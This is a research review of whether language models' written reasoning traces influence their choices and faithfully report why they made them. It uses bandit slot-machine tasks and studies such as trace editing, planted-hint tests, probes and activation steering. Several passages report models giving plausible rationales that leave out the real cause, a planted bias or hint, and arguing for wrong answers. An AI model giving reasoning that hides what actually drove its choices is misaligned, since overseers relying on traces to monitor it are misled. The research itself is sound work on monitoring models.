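*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested models mainly on single decisions without written reasoning, and separately asked them factual questions about the same situations. For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came in situations where the model answered every factual question correctly. GPT-6.1, a reasoning model, had the highest share. High shares are to be expected from models that usually get the facts right. GPT-6.1 answered every question correctly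 in 94% of situations, so about 94% of its wrong actions would fall in those situations if its errors had nothing to do with the facts.

Their condition is that the facts must determine the action, meaning that at least one action must be right in every situation that shares those facts. Schmied and colleagues' test meets this condition, because the prompt tells the model to follow UCB and the UCB values determine the choice except when they tie. Gemini's slot-machine trace doesn't meet it, because the better choice also depends on how many rounds are left, so it would be wrong to call Gemini's choice a failure to act on what it knew.

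### Whether the stated reason produced the choice

Coding the traces can show that a model miscalculated, left out the number of rounds remaining, or made a choice that contradicted its own calculations, but not that the reason in a trace produced the choice, even when the reason is sound and the choice fits it.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, as it moved through a small maze. They cut its reasoning off at many points and forced it to move, to see which move it favoured at each point. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the text explicitly committed to a move, the model's preference had settled before that sentence, typically more than 500 tokens earlier. A reason that first appears next to the commitment therefore probably came too late to have produced the preference.

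This doesn't mean the model had decided before it began to write. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from only 0.35 early in the reasoning to 0.92 by the last quarter. A random guess among four moves would have a probability of 0.25. Earlier parts of the text may well have shaped the decision. In three other cases, the model chose to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked the way.

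The elicited traces in the slot-machine game are much shorter than the lead that Okcu and colleagues measured, so their result may not carry over. But a researcher could use the same method, stopping Gemini after each sentence and asking for a number. If Gemini already answered with machine 1 before the sentence about the small sample, that sentence would be an unlikely cause of the choice. If the answer changed just after the sentence, the sentence would be a more likely cause, but only editing it could test whether the choice depends on it.

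## Experiments that test whether the trace affects the choice

Researchers can find out when a model's preference settles by cutting its reasoning short, as Okcu and colleagues did in their maze experiment. Editing the reasoning goes further, because the experimenter controls what the model reads before it chooses.

Such experiments can test whether the model would have chosen differently if the trace had been different (influence) and, separately, whether the trace describes the factors that produced the choice (faithfulness).

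A trace can influence a choice without being faithful. Suppose a model slightly favours whichever machine the prompt lists first. It might then write about that machine's good payouts, and those sentences might determine its choice. Deleting them would change the choice, but they don't mention the order of the list. It is also possible for a faithful trace to have no influence. ChatGPT's slot-machine trace is probably an example, since the higher average it cites would almost certainly have decided the choice without the trace.

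Many papers use the word "faithfulness" for both, so it helps to look at what each experiment changed and what it measured.

### Four ways to alter a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed the tests of influence that most later work builds on. Their model, an assistant with 175 billion parameters, predates reasoning models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers collected 100 traces that followed the words "Let's think step by step", then asked for the single most likely answer. The traces averaged four sentences. The researchers altered them in four ways:

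- **Cutting the trace short.** They kept none of the trace, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the answer is the same at every point, the reasoning probably came after the model had in effect settled on it.
- **Inserting a mistake.** A second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error. The researchers deleted everything after that sentence, let the original model continue, and asked for an answer.
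- **Paraphrasing.** A model that could not see the question reworded the start of the trace, and the original model continued from there. If accuracy fell, the exact wording might have been carrying information that a human reader would miss.
- **Replacing the trace with filler.** This repeats Wei and colleagues' test with dots, using rows up to the length of the longest trace for that question.

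In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the correct figure, so the model followed its altered trace instead of the prompt.

As in the earlier test, filler did not improve accuracy. Paraphrasing the trace also made little difference. The effects of cutting the trace and of inserting mistakes varied widely between tasks. In the table, a score of 0.44 roughly means that 44% of answers differed from the original answer, averaged over all the places where the researchers altered the trace.

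| Task | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Accuracy with a trace (%) | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
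| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The LogiQA result is the most relevant to decision tasks. The traces changed many answers, but accuracy rose by only one point, so traces can influence answers without improving accuracy much. Likewise, thinking out loud could change many of a model's choices in a bandit task without changing its average reward.

If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into the trace, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of correction with a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in a later step without comment.

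### Model size and the difficulty of the task

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with a full trace than with none. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sums were easier.

This is probably because a model doesn't need a trace to solve a problem it can already solve. Size may therefore matter only because larger models are more capable. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* asks whether task performance is a confounding variable. Comparing large and small models on problems they solve equally often without a trace would help separate the effects of size and capability.

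These results all concern influence, but *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a different pattern for faithfulness. Reasoning rarely changed the answer when the model already had a strong belief about it, but was more likely to be unfaithful when the belief was weak, so a test of influence can't replace a test of faithfulness.

### Causes that the trace leaves out

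To test faithfulness, researchers need to know at least one real cause of the model's answer, and the simplest way is to plant one. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, in an experiment summarised by Barez and colleagues. The prompt contained multiple-choice questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the position, and when the bias led to a wrong answer, they still wrote detailed arguments for that answer. This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stockings experiment.

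The experiment doesn't show whether the bias acted on the answer directly or slanted the reasoning, which then led to the answer. A 2024 post titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* takes the result as evidence against the idea that a question affects the answer only through the trace. That interpretation requires the traces to be roughly the same with and without the bias. But the models wrote arguments for the wrong answers, so the traces may have differed a lot.

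Later researchers planted more explicit hints, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)", and counted how often the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates seem to be lower for non-reasoning models. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports scores on the professor hint of 81.7% for the reasoning model QwQ 32B and 43.9% for the non-reasoning Qwen 2.5 72B. On a hint about unethically obtained information, the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 scored 32.8 points lower than the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

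These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The method also works only if models follow the hints. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used them much less often than earlier models did, according to a passage quoted in a post that nevertheless defends the method, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*.

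### Contradictions without a planted hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden causes of models' answers without adding any to the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", told them to think step by step, and collected ten answers to each question. The correct answer is "yes" for exactly one question in each pair, so a model that keeps answering "no" to both must be wrong about one.

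In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it often argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered "no". Each argument is fairly plausible, but together they suggest that something other than this reasoning biased the model towards "no".

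The researchers flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and its errors had to match that lean. The table shows, for some non-reasoning models, the share of 4,834 pairs that met all three.

| Model | Pairs flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
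| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell to 0.04% with thinking on and a small budget. Two models in the table, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, also played Zhang and colleagues' slot-machine game. GPT-4o-mini's rate is about 11 times DeepSeek-V3's, so their traces may not be equally reliable.

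The low rates are less certain than the high ones. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are ambiguous after filtering. This ambiguity could explain all of DeepSeek-V3's cases, but only a small part of GPT-4o-mini's. The rates also count only strong, consistent contradictions, so they don't measure how often a trace omits something.

Another difficulty is that reordering a question might change which facts the model recalls. If so, the trace would accurately report the facts behind the answer and omit only the effect of the wording. In about half of the flagged pairs for a typical model, only the facts were inconsistent, such as two different release dates for the same film. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same but the argument changed, which a difference in recall can't explain.

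### Models with known preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained preferences into models so that they would know what caused the models' choices. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. One agent, "Macbeth", chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the agent always chose the flat with the higher weighted total. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights.

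The models then made new choices by answering "A" or "B", and the researchers estimated from these choices how heavily the models weighted each attribute. In separate sessions, they asked the models to report the weights. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what buyers want can't explain the fine-tuned models' correlations.

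Extra training on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues say the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

So these models have some usable information about what drives their choices. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Unlike a model thinking out loud, these models never wrote a report before choosing, so the experiment doesn't test whether writing one affects the choice. The researchers also asked about each attribute by name, while a model thinking out loud might not mention an attribute even if it could describe its effect when asked.

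### Tests from 2026

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, changed the models' internal activity instead of editing their text. They ran five open models on each question twice, once answering directly and once after reasoning. A sparse autoencoder split each model's internal activity at the answer into separate features, which the researchers treat as concepts. They then removed from the direct run every feature that was active in both runs and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

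Removing the shared features lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features. But the amount of overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the size of the effect. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one of the paper's worked examples, some features with a large effect had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

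Wang and colleagues measured whether a model's direct and reasoned answers rest on the same internal basis. They used only questions on which the two answers agreed, which excludes every case where the reasoning changed the answer. Larger models generally scored higher on this measure, while Lanham and colleagues found that the trace had less influence on the answer in larger models. The results may differ because a capable model that would have given the same answer anyway, for the same reasons, can score high on Wang and colleagues' measure and low on Lanham and colleagues'.

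*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the logical structure of a trace with how the model actually depends on its steps. It maps which earlier steps each step needs as support, then measures how much the model's predictions also depend on other steps. A trace counts as less faithful if the answer depends heavily on a step that the trace doesn't present as a reason. On mathematics and multi-step questions, unfaithfulness was consistently associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but had little connection with whether the answer was right. The link with uncertainty agrees with the finding that unfaithful reasoning is more likely when beliefs are weak. It is a bad sign for bandit traces, because close choices are the ones that most need explaining.

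In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judged explanations by whether they help predict the effect of editing the prompt. All the main experiments used models in non-thinking mode. In one, Gemma 3 read a short program and, in 26 of 30 replies, misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the explanation that Gemma was relying on the names passed the test.

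That explanation came from a separate AI investigator, not from Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change the models' own behaviour. Their predictions improved on edits and types of prompt not in the training data. When the researchers applied the method to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with the full reasoning available.

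### The dispute over explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not, by itself, an explanation. They require the stated reasons to be sound, to causally affect the answer, and to include all the relevant causes. To test whether a statement is causally relevant, they propose replacing it with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning treated it as a way to interpret models, and recommend further checks before relying on it for that.

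Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), reply that planted-hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A short trace can't include everything that happens inside a model, so it may omit a hint and still describe other real causes. They report that many traces that fail a hint test, more than half in some models, pass other tests of faithfulness.

One test replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. This measures whether the trace influences the answer, so if a hint slanted the reasoning and the reasoning produced the answer, the trace would pass even if it never mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out doesn't make the rest false, but a missing cause can matter as much as a false one to someone trying to learn why a model made a choice.

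Another reply is that the difficulty of the task matters. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out that following a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything. The commenter has more hope for traces on problems that are too hard to solve without written steps. Lanham and colleagues' table gives this some support, because the traces had the most influence on algebra, where the model did badly without them. But the argument is stronger for the influence of traces than for their faithfulness, because a model may need to write out a calculation and still leave out why it chose that calculation.

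Arcuschin and colleagues take a more moderate position. They note that most of the reasoning they collected showed no contradiction, and suggest using traces to spot unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones. This seems reasonable for bandit tasks too, because a miscalculated average is a good reason to distrust a choice.

### Whether a bandit choice needs a trace

A model can choose between two slot machines without writing anything, so its choice need not depend on the trace. When one machine has paid 21 and 24 and the other has paid 6, the model may not need to write out its reasoning, much as with an easy science question.

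A model probably needs a trace more when the task is harder. With four machines and 200 rounds of raw payouts, it may have to write down the averages to compare them. When Schmied and colleagues told a model to calculate UCB values for every button, it would have struggled to produce most of them without written working. Even with a trace, a model can write a useful calculation and not act on it, as the gap they found between knowing and doing shows.

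Gemini and DeepSeek explored differently when asked to think out loud, so something about the request matters even in the two-machine game. But comparing games under two prompts can't separate the effect of the trace from the effect of being asked to think. Zhang and colleagues and Schmied and colleagues did not edit the traces in their bandit comparisons. Okcu and colleagues' maze experiment comes closer to isolating the trace's effect, but it cut the reasoning short and did not otherwise change its content.

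### Editing a bandit trace

The DeepSeek trace would be a good place to start. Machine 1 has paid 5 and 12, machine 2 has paid 10, and the trace compares averages of 8.5 and 10. An experimenter could do the following:

1. Cut the trace just after the two averages, because the later sentences announce the choice.
2. Change machine 2's stated average from 10 to 3.
3. Ask for a number at once, and record the probabilities of "1" and "2".
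4. Repeat the test, but let the model continue reasoning before it chooses.

Asking for the number immediately shows the direct effect of the stated average. Letting the model continue the trace before answering also allows it to build on the false average or correct it.

In the prompt, machine 2 still paid 10, so the prompt and the trace conflict. Changing each one separately shows which the choice follows.

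| Machine 2's payout in the prompt | Machine 2's average in the trace | Machine with the better average in the prompt | Machine with the better average in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If DeepSeek chooses machine 1 in the second row and machine 2 in the third, it is following the trace. If it does the opposite, it is probably reading the payouts directly. The experiment would also need harmless edits to the trace, such as changing 10 to 11, to check that a mismatch alone doesn't disturb the choice.

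Lanham and colleagues mainly measure how often the answer stays the same, which can mislead here because bandit choices are partly random. For the five payouts in the Gemini trace, the fitted equation gives machine 1 a probability of 0.42 for direct answers and 0.46 with thinking out loud. Two choices drawn independently, one from each condition, would match only 51% of the time. Two direct answers to the same prompt would also match only 51% of the time, so the low match rate isn't evidence that the trace strongly influences the choice. Comparing the choice probabilities before and after an edit to the trace avoids this problem.

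Similar overall probabilities don't rule out influence either, because each choice might still depend on which reason Gemini writes. To test this, an experimenter could insert the sentence about the small sample into replies where Gemini didn't write it, and delete it from replies where it did. Comparing the two groups of replies wouldn't be enough, because Gemini may write that sentence only when it is already more likely to choose machine 1.

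### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

Arcuschin and colleagues' reversed questions can be adapted to the two-machine game by swapping the machines' payout histories and keeping everything else the same. A player who responds only to the payouts should then swap choices too. Suppose Gemini still picks machine 1, but now gives its better average as the reason instead of its smaller number of tries. Each trace would be reasonable on its own, but a preference for the label "1" would better explain the two choices. Changing the reason this way is easy in bandit tasks because there is nearly always one argument for exploring and another for exploiting. The experimenter would need many replies to each version, since a single pair could differ by chance.

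One test, based on Karvonen and colleagues' approach, is to edit the payouts that the stated reason depends on. Adding one more payout of −7 from machine 1, early in the list, would leave its average at −7 but give both machines three tries, which would remove Gemini's stated reason for choosing machine 1. If that reason affects the choice, Gemini should choose machine 1 less often. The fitted equation predicts a small drop in the probability of that choice, from 0.46 to about 0.41. Detecting this reliably would take roughly 1,300 replies to each version. A larger imbalance in tries would make the test more sensitive.

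Researchers could use Plunkett and colleagues' method to compare what a model says with a known reason for its choices. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on choices by a simulated player who ignores uncertainty, and another on choices by a player with a large uncertainty bonus. They would then show both copies the same payouts and ask them to think out loud. If the copy trained to seek out uncertain machines mentioned uncertainty no more often than the other, a sentence such as "I have tried machine 1 less often" would be poor evidence of why a model chose that machine.

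## Evidence from activations inside the model

Editing a trace shows how the preceding text affects a choice. With an open model, which anyone can download and run, researchers can also examine the computation behind the choice. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. For example, gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers that each produce 2,880 numbers per token. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the three non-reasoning models in the slot-machine game, are closed, so the evidence in this section comes from other models.

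### What probes and sparse autoencoders measure

A probe is a simple equation that predicts something from activations. Suppose a researcher records a model's activations at the end of the prompt in 1,000 bandit rounds, along with the machine it then chose. The probe multiplies each activation by a fitted weight, adds up the results, and predicts machine 2 if the total is high enough. If it also predicts well in new rounds, the activations contained information about the choice before the model wrote anything. A common score is the AUC, the chance that a random round in which the model chose machine 2 gets a higher total than a random round in which it chose machine 1. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

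Wang and colleagues found shared concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which is trained without a target quantity. It learns to rebuild the activations from a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then look for a feature that rises and falls with a quantity such as uncertainty. Because they search many features, the best match will tend to look somewhat stronger than it is.

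Neither tool shows that the model uses the information the tool finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was about the same for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word representations that the models started with. In a bandit task, activations might likewise contain machine 1's average payout only because the payouts are in the prompt.

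To test whether information in the activations affects the model's choice, researchers can change the activations and see whether the choice changes. In a method called steering, they often take the difference between the average activations before two kinds of choice and add it to the activations while the model writes. If steering fails to change the choice, the information may still matter, because the direction that decodes best may not be the best one for steering (*ChainSearch*, 2026).

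### Gathering evidence and drawing a conclusion

A bandit player gathers evidence and earns rewards with the same choices, so a low score doesn't show whether they tried the wrong machines or misjudged the payouts. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two with a four-button game. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without earning anything, then names the button that favours red. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round.

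The best possible strategy succeeds in about 68% of games. Sampling loss is the part of a player's shortfall from that rate that would remain if they had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence they gathered. Inference loss is the rest, which comes from drawing a worse conclusion than that evidence allowed. Forty-six people played 100 games each and succeeded in about 61%. The table compares their results with the average for eight reasoning models.

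| Player | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning models, low effort | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Reasoning models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Extended reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 points but sampling loss by only 3.0. The amount of writing doesn't explain the difference, at least for gpt-oss-20b, which wrote about 8,000–12,000 tokens per sampling round and 2,000–5,000 for the conclusion. The best strategy in this game is to press whichever available button currently seems most likely to be the biased one, so a high sampling loss doesn't mean too little exploration in the bandit sense.

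The researchers also tested models without extended reasoning, limiting some to a single token and letting a "CoT" (chain-of-thought) group write up to 500. The CoT models reasoned unprompted, despite an instruction to reply with one letter, much like the models in Ariel and colleagues' mathematics tests. With extended reasoning, success rose by 40.0 points between the shortest and longest games, which was 29.4 points more than in the CoT group and 37.1 more than in the single-token group.

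These averages understate how useful short traces can be. Claude Sonnet 4, which ran in the CoT group without extended reasoning, had a sampling loss of 5.9 points and an inference loss of 3.0, close to the reasoning models' average at high effort. The CoT group also includes a small DeepSeek model trained to reason, so its averages don't reflect non-reasoning models alone.

Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a choice model to each player. With extended reasoning, the language models generally weighed early and late evidence more evenly, and their conclusions followed the evidence more closely. One 15-round game shows the difference. Button A had shown red three times out of four, C five out of seven, and B and D once out of two each. Each red multiplies a button's weight by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2:

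weight of A = 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17

weight of C = 1.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.76

B and D each have a weight of 0.36, so A has a 44% chance of being the biased button and C has a 29% chance. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote that C had come up red twice, and chose C. At high effort, it counted every result, found that A had the highest share of reds, and chose A.

Comparing each button's share of reds gives the right answer here, but it isn't the Bayesian calculation. The same method would favour a button with one red from one press over a button with nine reds from ten. A fitted equation in which evidence accumulates almost perfectly can therefore predict the model's choices even when the trace shows a different procedure.

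The researchers also tested whether activations inside gpt-oss-20b matched the fitted model's predictions, using 50 games at each effort level. Probes recovered the chosen button well at both levels (R² above 0.8, where 1 is perfect). For one example game, the researchers compared the activations in each round with the average activations for each button. The evidence in that game switched from favouring C to favouring A around round 11. As the fitted model had predicted, the activations at high effort moved away from C's average in round 12 and stayed closest to A's from round 14, while those at low effort stayed near C's throughout.

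Guiomar and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational, and there is a simpler explanation for the match. They averaged the activations over the last five tokens of each trace, where the model often names its choice, so the activations may mostly reflect the letter it has just written. The activations also pass near the average for B between C and A, and in what appears to be the same game, B was the only button available in round 13. Because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, the result may not apply to elicited traces, which are much shorter.

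### Uncertainty and the value of open options

People also explore to open up new possibilities. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) studies this with Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to create new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The paper calls the value of keeping options open "empowerment". The element "human" has far more empowerment than "alien" because it leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to only one. The paper measures uncertainty by how rarely the player has used an element.

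Over 500 turns, people created 42 elements on average, and the reasoning model o1 created 177. Three non-reasoning models created between 9 and 35, with GPT-4o creating the most. The non-reasoning models' choices depended mainly on uncertainty and hardly at all on empowerment.

To find out why, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the non-reasoning models. The feature that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. The feature that correlated most strongly with uncertainty was in layer 2 (0.73), and the one that correlated most strongly with empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The researchers suggest that the model thinks "too fast", settling on a choice before its later layers have processed empowerment.

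The order of the layers only weakly supports that claim. All 80 of the model's layers run before it produces a token, so information in layer 72 can still affect the choice. Also, a feature in layer 1 might predict choices only because the model often picks certain elements. When Pan and colleagues set the empowerment feature to zero, empowerment influenced the choices even less than before, which suggests that the late layers do affect the choices somewhat. Setting the uncertainty feature to zero made most of the model's moves invalid, so that test couldn't show how uncertainty affects exploration.

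If the account is right, writing before choosing should help, because a model could put a result from its late layers into words that its early layers could then use when processing the next tokens. The researchers gave GPT-4o a prompt that combined chain-of-thought instructions, self-reflection and strategy hints. With this prompt, GPT-4o created 43 elements on average, which was not a significant improvement (p = 0.304). But the main experiment had only five games per setting, and if this test was as small, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

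### Steering exploration in a bandit task

In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) used a task much closer to the slot-machine game. They gave Mixtral-8x7B, an open non-reasoning model, a choice of two buttons and asked it to write a thought before each press. Like GPT-4 in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' games, it tended to settle on one button too early. When the buttons' true average payouts were 99 and 101 and single payouts had a standard deviation of 10, it often settled on the worse button.

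The researchers generated 25 replies from each history to measure how undecided the model was. Their measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over the buttons

In the entropy formula, p(a) is the share of replies that choose button a. Entropy is 0.69 for an even split and 0.17 when 24 of 25 replies match. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any thoughts, and gave more weight to histories with higher entropy. Adding the resulting direction to Mixtral's activations as it wrote made its choices more varied, and its thoughts expressed more uncertainty and more interest in gathering information. Raising the temperature had little effect on the choices, even at settings high enough to make replies unusable.

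The steering experiment is better evidence than a correlation because changing Mixtral's activations changed its behaviour. It shows that the activations carry usable information about how undecided the model is. However, steering changed both the thought and the choice, so it doesn't show whether the change in the thought caused the change in the choice. The more varied choices could also be random rather than directed exploration.

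*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports a comparable result for a model moving between groups of related concepts. Steering one layer of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model raised its rate of switching to a new group from 29% to 70%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 7%.

Rahn and colleagues also followed one game to see when Mixtral's thoughts affected its choices. After each token of a thought, they generated 20 continuations and counted how many chose the first button. In round 4, the share changed as the thought progressed. By round 17, it no longer did. A thought can therefore affect the choice early in a game and stop affecting it later, though one game isn't enough to tell how common this is.

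### Decoding the answer before the trace

If the choice in round 17 no longer depends on the thought, a probe should be able to predict the choice before the thought begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict answers to yes-or-no questions this early in five non-reasoning models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The prompt gave four worked examples, asked the model to "verbalize how you are thinking about the problem", and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers applied the probe to the activations at the final colon. The table averages the results over the five models.

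| Question | Probe's AUC | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.996 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.748 | 68.6 | 78.2 |

The probe predicted the model's answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where reasoning barely changed accuracy, and least well on logic, where reasoning helped most. The smallest Qwen model got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right with reasoning, but the probe's AUC for predicting its answers was 0.988, so the probe must have predicted many of its mistakes too rather than simply detecting the correct answer.

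A model can still change an answer that a probe can predict. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task.

The researchers also steered the models along the probe's direction, which changed answers more often than steering along random directions of the same size. The traces often changed to suit the new answer. In one, the model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. They acknowledge that they also applied the steering to the answer itself, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning.

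*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when two reasoning models decided whether to use a software tool. Probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the models began reasoning. When a user asked to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally declined. After steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On the main benchmark, the strongest steering reversed 49–62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with thinking on, but only 18–29% with thinking off. One possible reason is that steering acts on every token, so a long trace gives it more chances to change the outcome.

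The answer appears earlier in the activations when the question is easier. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied probes throughout the traces of two large reasoning models. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident from start to finish in 215 of 522 traces. On graduate-level science questions, the probe was much less accurate at first and improved gradually during the reasoning. Traces in which the probe was confident throughout had fewer than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step as the others. A change of mind in a trace is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, at least in a reasoning model.

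### What an early answer means for a reader

Even if a probe can decode an answer before the trace begins, the trace may still give the real reasons for that answer. A trace can be accurate without influencing the choice, as ChatGPT's slot-machine trace probably is. Early decoding shows when information about the answer becomes available, but it doesn't show whether the stated reasons are true.

Even the best probe can predict close choices only to a limited extent in advance. The activations at the end of the prompt depend only on the prompt, so they would be the same on every replay of the payouts from the Gemini trace, apart from small rounding differences. Under the fitted equation, that choice is nearly even, so the best possible probe would always predict machine 2 and be right 54% of the time. The replies would differ because tokens are selected at random, either in the trace or at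 the final digit.

A high AUC over a whole game could therefore come mostly from rounds where one machine is clearly ahead. None of these studies tried to predict which machine a non-reasoning model would choose before it thought out loud. To do this, a researcher could group an open model's game histories by how evenly its choices split, then apply the probe at the end of the prompt and after each sentence of the reply. In the close rounds, a jump in the probe's accuracy after a particular sentence would show where the replies begin to diverge.
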